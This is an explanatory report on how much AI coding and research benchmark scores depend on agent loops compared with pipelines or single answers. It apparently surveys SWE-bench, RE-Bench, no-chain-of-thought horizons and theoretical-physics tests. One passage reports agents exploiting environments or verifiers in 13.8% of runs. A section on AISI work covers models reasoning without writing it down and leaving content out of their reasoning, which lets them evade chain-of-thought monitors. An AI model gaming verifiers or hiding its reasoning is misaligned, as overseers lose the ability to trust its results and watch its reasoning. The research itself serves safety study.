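# How Much AI Performance on Coding and Research Tasks Depends on Working in Many Steps

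## Single answers, fixed pipelines and agent loops

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Companies and laboratories use these models to repair software, write new programs and carry out parts of machine-learning research, and they measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A person can accept a model's first reply to a task as final, but more often the model works inside software that lets it open files, run code, read the output and try again, for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Most headline scores on coding and research tasks come from this multi-step method. The same model usually scores lower when it can reply only once, and the size of the drop depends on the task, the software around the model and how evaluators compare the two scores.

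### Model calls, tokens and the context window

In a model call, a program sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a reply. Both consist of tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word or a syllable. The model writes the reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the reply so far. The model retains nothing from a call after it ends, so for a later call to build on an earlier one, a program has to copy the earlier text into the new prompt.

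The context window is the largest number of tokens that prompt and reply can take up together. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its coding tasks from projects that average 438,000 lines of code. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is more than four million tokens, while the models tested in the paper accepted between about 16,000 and 100,000. Newer models accept a million or more, but most of an average project still doesn't fit. Someone or something must therefore select the few files relevant to the task.

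### One bug in four arrangements

In an invented example, a user reports that an online shop's page crashes when the basket is empty. The function `average_price` in `pricing.py` divides the sum of the prices in a basket by the number of items, so an empty basket makes it divide by zero. The obvious fix, returning 0 for an empty basket, would make another file, `report.py`, give wrong results. That file calls the same function, skips any basket that triggers the division error, and counts every basket with an average price of 0 as a giveaway. It would therefore count empty baskets as giveaways, and an existing test of the report would fail. Returning `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, works in both places.

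**An answer without written reasoning** gives the model the least opportunity to work through the problem. The prompt contains the bug report and the contents of `pricing.py`, which a person or a search tool picked. The model starts writing the patch with its first token. It can use only the prompt and what it learned in training, and will probably write `return 0`.

**A bounded answer with reasoning** starts from the same prompt, but the model first writes out a chain of thought. It may list the possible repairs (0, `None`, an error message) and note that other code could depend on the choice. If `pricing.py` contains a hint, such as a neighbouring function that returns `None` for missing values, reasoning makes the model more likely to use it. Without a hint, the model still has to guess, because reasoning adds computation but no new facts about the shop. Answers with and without written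 reasoning are both bounded, even when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of tokens, because each is one response to one prompt, with no action on an outside environment and no chance to revise after feedback.

**A fixed pipeline** is a series of model calls in an order that a program sets in advance. For the shop, the first call might receive the bug report and a list of file names and return the files most likely to be relevant. The program pastes those files into a second prompt and requests four patches. A procedure called a selector then runs the shop's existing tests on each patch and submits one that passes. If three patches return 0 and one returns `None`, the tests eliminate the three. The test failures are new information, but they go only to the selector and not to a later model call, so the pipeline cannot correct the patches if all four return 0. A designer could add a repair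 call, but would have to foresee the need for it. A well-known example in coding is Agentless, which *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes as a pipeline of localisation, repair and validation.

**An agent loop** hands the choice of the next move to the model. In outline:

```
history = task description + list of permitted actions
while budget remains:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "submit": stop
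    result = run(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

Each pass through the loop is one step, and the budget may limit steps, tokens, money or time. On the shop's bug, the model might first search for `average_price` and find it in both files. It opens `pricing.py`, runs the function on an empty basket and gets the crash from the bug report. It edits the function to return 0 and runs the tests. The report test fails because it counts 2 giveaways instead of 1. The model therefore opens `report.py` and sees the cause. It changes the 0 to `None`, runs the tests again and submits. The model found the information it needed only after writing a wrong patch, and no one had planned for it to look at `report.py` at that point.

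The scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies the tools, the prompts and the loop or pipeline. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, makes the same distinction between pipelines and loops. It calls a system a "workflow" if predefined code directs the model calls, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns of higher costs and compounding errors. Errors compound because an early misreading stays in the history and affects every later call. The guide adds that a single call with retrieved documents and a few examples is enough for many applications.

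Some real systems fall between fixed pipelines and agent loops. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) examined 80 approaches that developers had submitted to two public rankings by July 2025. Besides fixed execution and full autonomy, they needed a middle category, in which humans define the stages and permitted transitions while the model decides what to do within and across stages. They found that no single architecture consistently reached the top. This is limited evidence about the loop's effect, because the entries also differ in the underlying model. To isolate that effect, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same tasks, once in a fixed pipeline and once in an agent loop.

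### The main benchmarks

A SWE-bench task consists of a real issue from the code-hosting site GitHub, either a bug report or a feature request, and the codebase as it stood before the developers resolved it. The system must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The scorer applies the patch and runs one or more tests that failed before the developers' own change and passed after it. The system does not receive these tests. The scorer also runs other tests, a median of 51 per task, to check whether existing functions still work. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved, and the original set has 2,294 tasks.

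SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024, after human annotators had removed tasks with unclear issues or unfair tests. Most of the tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the annotators estimated 39% would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. OpenAI has since abandoned the subset. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it cites growing contamination, meaning that models have seen the tasks in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

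*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 longer tasks from 41 codebases, 18 of them privately owned by startups. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Tasks are scored as in the original benchmark, but each also comes with a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of functions and classes. OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

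RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making code for graphics processors run faster. The AI system starts from a working program and, in most problems, can measure its own score as often as time allows. METR sets the starting program's score at 0 and a strong reference solution's at 1, with no pass mark. It compares AI systems with human experts who had eight hours.

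Another METR measure, the time horizon, puts tasks of very different sizes on one scale. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

### Two measures of loss

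Suppose a model resolves 60% of a set of tasks in an agent loop and 24% with bounded answers. The model loses 36 percentage points. Its retained share, another measure of the loss, is the restricted score divided by the score in the loop, here 24/60, or 40%. The same formula applies when the restricted system is a fixed pipeline.

The two measures can rank the same losses in opposite order, as these invented cases show.

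| Case | Agent loop | Bounded answer | Points lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling scores | 60% | 24% | 36 | 40% |
| Scores near 0 | 4% | 1% | 3 | 25% |
| Scores near 100 | 98% | 90% | 8 | 92% |
| Middling case, plus an equal number of trivial tasks | 80% | 62% | 18 | 78% |
| Middling case, plus an equal number of impossible tasks | 30% | 12% | 18 | 40% |

When scores are near 0, even a severe restriction can lower them by only a few points, so the loss looks small unless the retained share is used to show that three-quarters of the successes have gone. The retained share is also unstable when there are so few successes. On 500 tasks, scores of 4% and 1% are 20 successes and 5, and two more lucky patches under the restriction would raise the retained share from 25% to 35%. When scores are near 100, both measures make the loss look small, although failures in the table's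 third case rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%. The failure rate matters most to someone who must check and repair every failure.

The last two rows describe the same model. Adding tasks that anyone can solve to a benchmark halves the points lost and nearly doubles the retained share. Adding impossible tasks also halves the points lost but doesn't change the retained share. Both happen in practice. Most of SWE-bench Verified is easy for current systems, and some of it is close to impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of its tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about one in six of all tasks, had tests that reject working solutions.

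Retained share needs particular care on RE-Bench because it is a ratio, so it depends on which score counts as zero. METR set zero at a working program. If it had set zero at an empty file, every system's retained share would be higher.

### What can spoil a comparison

A loop usually uses far more computation than a single reply. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens and the longest reached 877 million. Some of these tokens are reread text, because every call in a loop receives the history again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps ends with a history of 100,000 tokens but has processed about five million. When a loop this large beats a single answer of limited length, the gain may come from feedback or just from the extra computation.

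A fairer test lets the model give many bounded answers. The usual statistic is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a whole benchmark, evaluators compute this for each task and take the average. (With n recorded attempts at a task, c of them successful, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n.) The average hides a good deal. Take the model with 24% on bounded answers. If it has a 24% chance on every task, four attempts bring it to 67%, above its score in the loop. If it always solves the same 24% of tasks and never the others, four attempts leave it at 24%. Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful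 attempt. Without a perfect selector, a system that must submit one patch will score lower.

A comparison between a pipeline and an agent loop may be biased because one of the scaffolds is poor. Brand and Denain report that OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 23% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a widely used agent loop, and 33.2% in the Agentless pipeline, which is 144% of the loop's score. The gap is wider for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528, which scores 33% in the evaluators' own runs with SWE-agent's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's reported results with Agentless. Some models in the evaluators' runs often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt, so these gaps don't show that acting on feedback makes models worse. The pipeline can also be the poor scaffold. Deng and colleagues tried Agentless on their longer tasks, found that it had difficulty with edits to several files, and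 reported results only for SWE-agent, with a cap of 50 steps.

Training can also favour one arrangement. Brand and Denain point out that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. A model that has practised thousands of repairs in a loop has learned to open a file before editing it, and may do badly when it must write the patch without seeing the file. Its single-answer score understates what a model with the same resources could reach if trained for single answers. Similarly, the agent-loop score of a model without practice in tool use understates what a model with the same resources could reach if trained to use tools.

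Memorised tasks probably inflate the scores of single answers most, since a model that saw the published repair in training has less need to search or test. Such tasks would then make agent loops look less valuable than they are on new work. Cheating has the opposite effect. An agent that can act on its environment can also tamper with it, and *SWE-Marathon* reports attempts to exploit the environment or the verifier in 13.8% of runs. A model that only writes a reply has much less opportunity to do this, so some of the loop's advantage may come from cheating unless the benchmark's designers block such shortcuts.

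### Why the question matters

Several researchers have proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI from systems that answer questions or perform limited services, rather than from autonomous agents that pursue their own goals. If such systems are much less capable than agents, competing developers may be unwilling to limit themselves to them.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues for building AI as bounded services. His model example is a translation system, which could draw on superhuman knowledge of the world and still only translate text. In his view, a broad enough collection of such services, including one that develops new services, would amount to general intelligence, and agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals would then add little of value.

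*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower system, called "Scientist AI", that would take a question and a candidate answer and return the probability that the answer is right. It would have no persistent goals and no memory between queries. The paper's boldest claim for the system's usefulness is that probabilistic predictions can be turned into designs for experiments, so scientific discovery would not require agents trained by reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues concede that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having outside software carry out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, which puts any agency the system needs in explicit, auditable code around the predictor,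 behind a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky. The paper's proof rests on stated assumptions about training and covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not the safety of agents that someone builds on top. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, lists such extensions as current research in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects systems of this sort to lose to agents. Part of the argument is economic. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, so users will be tempted to remove the reviewer. The stronger part is about intelligence. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next, and statisticians have long known that adaptive designs can reach a conclusion with a fraction of the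 data that a fixed design needs. An agent can also do as well as a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from exploration. GPT-4o's results show why these conditions matter, since a loop with more options did not guarantee a better score.

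The proposals also allow more repeated work than the label "question-answerer" suggests. Drexler counts stable, task-oriented agents among his services, and a loop that repairs one bug within a fixed budget and then stops would qualify. The code around the 2026 predictor may call it many times and use other tools. A large drop in performance from an agent loop to a bounded answer would therefore count heavily against a system that may answer only once. For a predictor inside explicit code, a more relevant test is how much of the agent loop's performance a fixed pipeline retains.

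## Reasoning and self-checking without outside feedback

A model that gives a bounded answer has no environment to act on, but it can still reason and check its work. The network computes before it produces its first token. If the prompt allows a chain of thought, the model can also try an approach in writing, notice a mistake and start again. A program can send the finished answer back to the same model for criticism. None of this adds new facts. That limit was decisive for the shop's bug, because the reason to prefer `None` was in a file the model never saw. A mathematical problem usually states everything needed to solve it, so the lack of an environment may matter little there.

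### Answers without a chain of thought

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports on *Think Fast*, a 2026 study of what models can do when they must answer immediately. With colleagues from several research groups, they gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks on subjects including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning first. The headline results use only benchmarks with very short answers, often a single token, because a model that writes a long answer can reason inside it, for example in the comments of a program.

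To put such different questions on one scale, the researchers used the average time a person needs with pencil, paper and a calculator but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and for others the team ran small trials. For the rest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of measured ones. The team then fitted a curve to each model's results, as METR does for its time horizons:

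p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln t + b)))

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of answering it correctly. The slope a is negative because success falls as questions take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is exp(−b/a), the value of t at which p(t) is one half.

GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. A second scale, which doesn't use human times, rates each question by the shortest written reasoning that led o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, to a correct answer in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 has an even chance of correctly answering questions rated at about 1,500 tokens, so a newer model can do internally some of the work that an older one had to write out.

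The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Fitting only the questions with measured human times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but a wider interval of 166 to 1,883 days. The yearly doubling therefore describes past growth fairly well but is a weak basis for prediction. METR's horizon for agents, which are allowed to reason in writing and use tools, has grown about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they think accounts for most of the gains in capability since GPT-4.

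Some of the questions test recall of facts, so the horizon is an imperfect measure of reasoning. It may also be too low. Developers train current models to reason before they answer, so answering immediately is unfamiliar to them, and a better prompt might improve their performance.

### GPT-6 Astra at the top of the scale

In September 2026 the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. They prompted it to give its final answer as the first token and then stop, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the model's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The original study had projected, by extrapolation, a 50% horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

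The range is wide because the suite has become too easy to show at what task length Astra fails half the time. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fitted slope is only −0.276, so the predicted success rate falls slowly as questions get longer, from 80% at one minute to 50% at two and a half hours. Small changes in the scores therefore move the horizon a long way. If b rises by 0.5, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 62%, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(0.5/0.276), or about six.

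The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. They also tried other numbers of benchmarks and other task lengths. The medians and intervals in the table come from refitting the curve thousands of times to resampled data.

| Data used for the fit | Median 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer benchmarks as they are | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to beyond the suite's range |
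| The same, plus three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

The upper limit of one hour thus depends on failures that nobody observed. The researchers argue that a model which does badly on some short puzzles would surely score zero on long versions of them. That is plausible for puzzles, but it doesn't follow that Astra would fail every kind of two-hour question. Its results are too uneven for one curve to describe them well. Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% of the abstract pattern puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, up from 1%. On sudoku it improved only from 25% to 31%. The 16 benchmarks that still give a usable curve when fitted separately have horizons from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. Their median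 is between two and three minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's overall figure. However, this median leaves out the benchmarks that Astra nearly completed, including several on which it had gained most. The lower limit of 8 minutes is safer than the upper one, but it still combines tasks on which Astra is very strong with others on which it is weak.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports a similar jump in mathematics alone. AISI studies reasoning without written working because software that monitors a model by reading its reasoning cannot detect what the model works out without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, without written working Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the models AISI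 had tested before could solve only problems that take about six minutes. Both times are estimates for competition mathematics and do not carry over to finding a fault in a large codebase.

AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. The length of a chain of thought is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning went into an answer when comparing single answers with loops.

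These gains do not seem to come mainly from practice in writing out reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a chain of thought to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the base model, which is the network before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If this link holds, the score for immediate answers should keep rising as developers train better base models, even if nobody trains for it.

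### What written reasoning adds

A language model passes every token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. This limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it writes its first token. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so a chain of thought lets the model store an intermediate result and use all its layers again for the next step.

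Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Researchers added meaningless counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) to some of Astra's prompts, still without letting the model reason in writing. The numbers gave the network more positions at which to compute, but no information about the problem. With 500 of them, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose by about four percentage points. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, adding ten counting tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

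A model cannot record a result by counting, however, and many problems require one result before the next step can begin. One example is finding the smallest positive number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 2 when divided by 7. A model that reasons in writing can list the numbers that meet the last condition in order (2, 9, 16, 23). It divides each by 5, rejects the first three and keeps 23, then checks that 23 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Because the problem states the conditions the answer must meet, the model can propose candidates, test them and drop the failures within one response, much as an agent does with patches and tests.

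The number of dependent steps that fit into one response depends heavily on how reliable each step is. If a model performs each step correctly with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, it completes N steps with probability p^N. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

N = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, that is 69 steps, and with 99.9% it is 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) starts from this effect and uses a synthetic task to measure how long models can carry out a procedure, both standard models and models that reason before answering.

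The same formula applies to self-checking. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors, the remaining error rate is 0.1%, and the feasible length rises from 69 steps to 693 without any new information. In practice the gain will often be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a definition will probably misunderstand it again when it checks, and a check can also replace a correct step with a wrong one. Outside feedback is valuable partly because a failing test can reveal a misunderstanding that the model would repeat in its own check.

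One of the *Think Fast* benchmarks tests chains of lookups in which each result determines the next lookup. Without any written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 63% of the questions, and Astra answered all of them, including chains of ten. Ten lookups are few compared with the hundreds of steps in a long calculation, but these results show that current models no longer need to write down every intermediate result. Some reasoning that once needed a written chain of thought can now happen inside the network, and some trial and error that once needed several calls can now happen in the chain of thought.

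### Drafting, checking and revising proofs

A program can separate checking from solving by giving each its own model call. The first call drafts a proof, the second looks for errors, and a third receives the draft with the list of errors and writes a new version. The program repeats the last two calls until the checker finds no more errors or the budget runs out. All the feedback in this fixed pipeline comes from the model itself.

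Huang and Yang describe such a procedure in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). Their pipeline does not depend on one particular language model. It reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition in which school students must write full proofs.

The procedure relies on strictly separating checking from correcting. The checking call's instructions require it to go through the entire solution step by step and justify its verdict on each step, without correcting anything. It sorts the faults it finds into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error breaks the chain of logic. Examples include a miscalculation and the false inference that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. (With A = 5, B = 4, C = 10 and D = 1, this would give −5 > 3.) A justification gap is an incomplete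 part of the argument. After a critical error, the checker ignores all steps that depend on it but still examines any independent parts of the proof. The next draft can keep those parts, which a fresh attempt would have to find again.

The ban on repairs probably matters because a model trying to complete a proof can easily fill a gap implicitly and fail to report it. A separate call also has a cleaner context, because it contains only the finished proof, whereas a model that checks its work inside a long chain of thought still has all its abandoned attempts in context.

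The gain from such a pipeline depends on how good the checker is. In an invented example, 30% of a model's drafts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct drafts and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 27 correct and 7 wrong ones, so a program that requests new drafts until the checker accepts one ends with a correct proof 79% of the time. If the checker accepts half of the wrong drafts, that figure falls to 44%. If it accepts 10% of them but the program requires two acceptances in a row, the figure rises to 97%, provided the two checks err independently. Two calls to the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, though, and both checks may miss the same flaw.

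The medal result came from the whole pipeline, so it combines the effects of criticism, more attempts and more computation. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same model an equal number of tokens to write independent drafts and have the same checker choose among them. If the revising pipeline still did better, the advantage would come from building on earlier drafts.

Proofs are a favourable case for the proposals to replace agents with bounded services or predictors. The pipeline has no goals beyond the problem at hand, and a person can read every draft and criticism. But research in other fields often depends on calculations or data that a model cannot produce by careful writing.

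### Theoretical physics with tools

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert in the relevant area would typically need a day or less for each. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33. It worked in an agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, where it could search the web, write and run scripts, and read the output, so its high score on these research calculations doesn't show what models can do by reasoning alone. The researchers set no limit on tokens and allowed eight hours for most problems.

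They also ran each system with local tools but without web search. The last column of the table gives the retained share under this restriction.

| System | Correct with web search and local tools | Correct with local tools only | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 | 91% |
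| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 | 93% |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 | 124% |

Both columns are scores for agent loops, so they don't show what the models would achieve with bounded answers, but they do show that looking things up added little. The researchers ran each system only once under each condition, and they regard the differences as well within statistical uncertainty. Many of the problems require formulas from specialised papers, which the models evidently knew from training. Some of the models solved one problem offline even though a person could not understand its notation without consulting the paper behind it. The same would not be true of a company's private code, which no model can have learned from published texts.

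The search sometimes led to errors. For one problem, Opus found a relevant paper and used its initial data, although the question specified other values. It did not make this mistake offline. Another problem asks for the Page time of a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. The Page time is a characteristic time in the release of information from the black string. The question is about four dimensions, but Gemini and GLM found formulas in a paper on a similar five-dimensional case and applied them without changing the dimension. Offline, they and DeepSeek made a different error, calculating lengths where the problem calls for areas. GLM scored better without the web largely because of a group of linked problems. With web access, it made a sign error early in the group and carried it through the rest, the kind of compounding error that Anthropic's guide warns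 about.

Running code was probably more important than searching. To find the Page time, a solver has to adapt a set of differential equations, handle their singular points and solve them numerically. A problem about air or water flowing over a flat plate needs a three-dimensional simulation. A model could write the right script in a bounded answer, but it could not report the number the script prints without running it. Written reasoning may well be enough for problems that are purely algebraic or need only light calculation. A run without any tools would show how many of the 50 problems fall into each group.

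The token counts also suggest that Astra did not need the loop just to have enough room to write. With web access, it processed about 750,000 tokens per problem but wrote only about 18,000 of them, which would fit comfortably into one response. The rest was input, mostly reread text. DeepSeek wrote about 460,000 tokens per problem, 25 times as many, and solved 27 problems. So longer work is not a sign of better work across different models, and weaker models may use more steps because they make more mistakes. Extra steps could still help within one model.

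Astra's score also rose because it was right on several problems where the experts' own solutions were wrong. The researchers had first marked these answers as incorrect, but the experts found subtle errors in their solutions when they rechecked the problems. The one problem Astra missed, which no system solved, asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its solution involves a play on the question's wording.

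Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which the solver extends a known result with known techniques. A human had already chosen each question and made sure it had a definite answer. In the researchers' experience, current agents are not good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is still interesting. A test that scores only final answers cannot measure that skill, whether the model works in a loop or replies once.

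### The 2026 proofs of open problems

AI systems have done mathematics well beyond such exercises. Chandra and colleagues credit AI agents with two proofs from 2026. One shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, which settles one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other concerns percolation, a model in which each link of an infinite grid is open or closed at random. It proves that there is no infinite connected cluster at the critical density, the threshold above which one appears. The researchers define an agent as a language model in a scaffold with access to tools, so neither proof counts as an example of a bounded answer. They don't report how many steps either proof took.

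At least the running time is known for the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over classical ones. The startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model, and the system found the proof on the third day, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The number of steps can't be worked out from the running time, because the system may have made one call after another or thousands at once, and each call may have contained a short reply or a very long chain of thought.

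A long run also doesn't prove that a single answer would have failed. The system may have needed three days because each stage built on lemmas from the stage before, in which case the loop was essential. Or it may have produced many separate proofs until one was right. If a single attempt had a 2% chance of success, 150 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one correct proof. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every logical step by computer, could identify a correct one. The successful proof would then be a bounded answer, and the system would have spent the days generating and rejecting the others.

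How the checker is used also matters. A system that submits unfinished proofs to Lean and reads the error messages receives outside feedback, just as a coding agent does from tests. If Lean only certifies the finished proof, the model has found the argument without that feedback. Either process can produce a formal proof, so telling them apart requires the record of the run, including the failed attempts and the results that later calls reused.

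## Finding the relevant code: one long prompt or a step-by-step search

The information needed to fix a bug is usually somewhere in a codebase of thousands of files. An agent can search for it step by step, while a model that answers only once depends on a prompt containing either a few files chosen beforehand or the whole codebase. Comparing these setups gives an idea of how much of the agent's advantage comes from finding information rather than testing fixes.

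### SWE-bench without a loop

When Jimenez and colleagues first tested models on SWE-bench in 2023, they used a single prompt per task instead of a loop. A retrieval program called BM25 ranked each project's files by the words they shared with the issue. A script pasted the top files into the prompt, up to a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens, and added an example of a patch file. The model then had to write a patch. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the study, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

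Poor retrieval by BM25 explained only part of the low scores. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 found all the files that the developers' patch had edited in about 40% of tasks, and none of them in almost half. The researchers also tested an "oracle" version that supplied exactly the edited files. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8% with these files, and to 5.9%, triple its BM25 score, when the researchers cut them down to the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side.

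Irrelevant code also lowered scores. When the BM25 limit increased from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the share of tasks with every edited file in the prompt rose from 26% to 46%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

Even the oracle prompt can leave out something essential, because understanding a repair may require files that the repair doesn't edit. For the online shop's bug, the prompt would lack `report.py`.

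Many answers failed before any test could run because the patching program could not apply them. In the BM25 version, it applied only 43% of Claude 2's patches. Models probably see few patch files in training, but having Claude 2 write out whole files instead lowered its oracle score from 4.8% to 2.2%.

Scores have since risen sharply. By February 2026 the best result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These systems generally work in agent loops, but their models are also far better than Claude 2, so we can't tell from these scores how much the loop contributes.

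### The whole codebase in one prompt

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, asked how much a system would lose without the step-by-step search. They point out that the whole codebase in a SWE-bench task is available from the start, whereas an agent on an unfamiliar website has to click to see the next page. A model with a large enough context window could therefore read all the code.

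Most of the codebases are too big even for the two million tokens that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts, so a program first removes comments, documentation, tests and files in other programming languages. This raises the share of tasks whose codebase fits from 21% to 85%. For the remaining tasks, the model receives the issue and a list of folders and files, without their contents, and ranks them by likely relevance. The program then adds files in that order until the prompt is full. Recall of the files that needed editing was 98.8%.

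In Jiang and colleagues' DirectSolve method, the model is instructed to copy out the code relevant to the issue, reason through the repair and write the edits, all in a single call. Copying moves the important lines from somewhere among a million tokens to just before the point where the model writes its patch. In a second method, SelectSolve, the long-context model only picks six files, and a model with a smaller context window but better coding skills uses them to write the patch. The separate ranking and repair calls technically make SelectSolve a short fixed pipeline, but the model that writes the patch can't request another file.

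The researchers compared both methods with the Agentless pipeline and CodeAct, the agent loop of the open-source scaffold OpenHands. The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model that writes the patch | DirectSolve | SelectSolve | Agentless | CodeAct loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 39.2% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | – | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 48.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro picks the files) | 45.2% | 58.0% |

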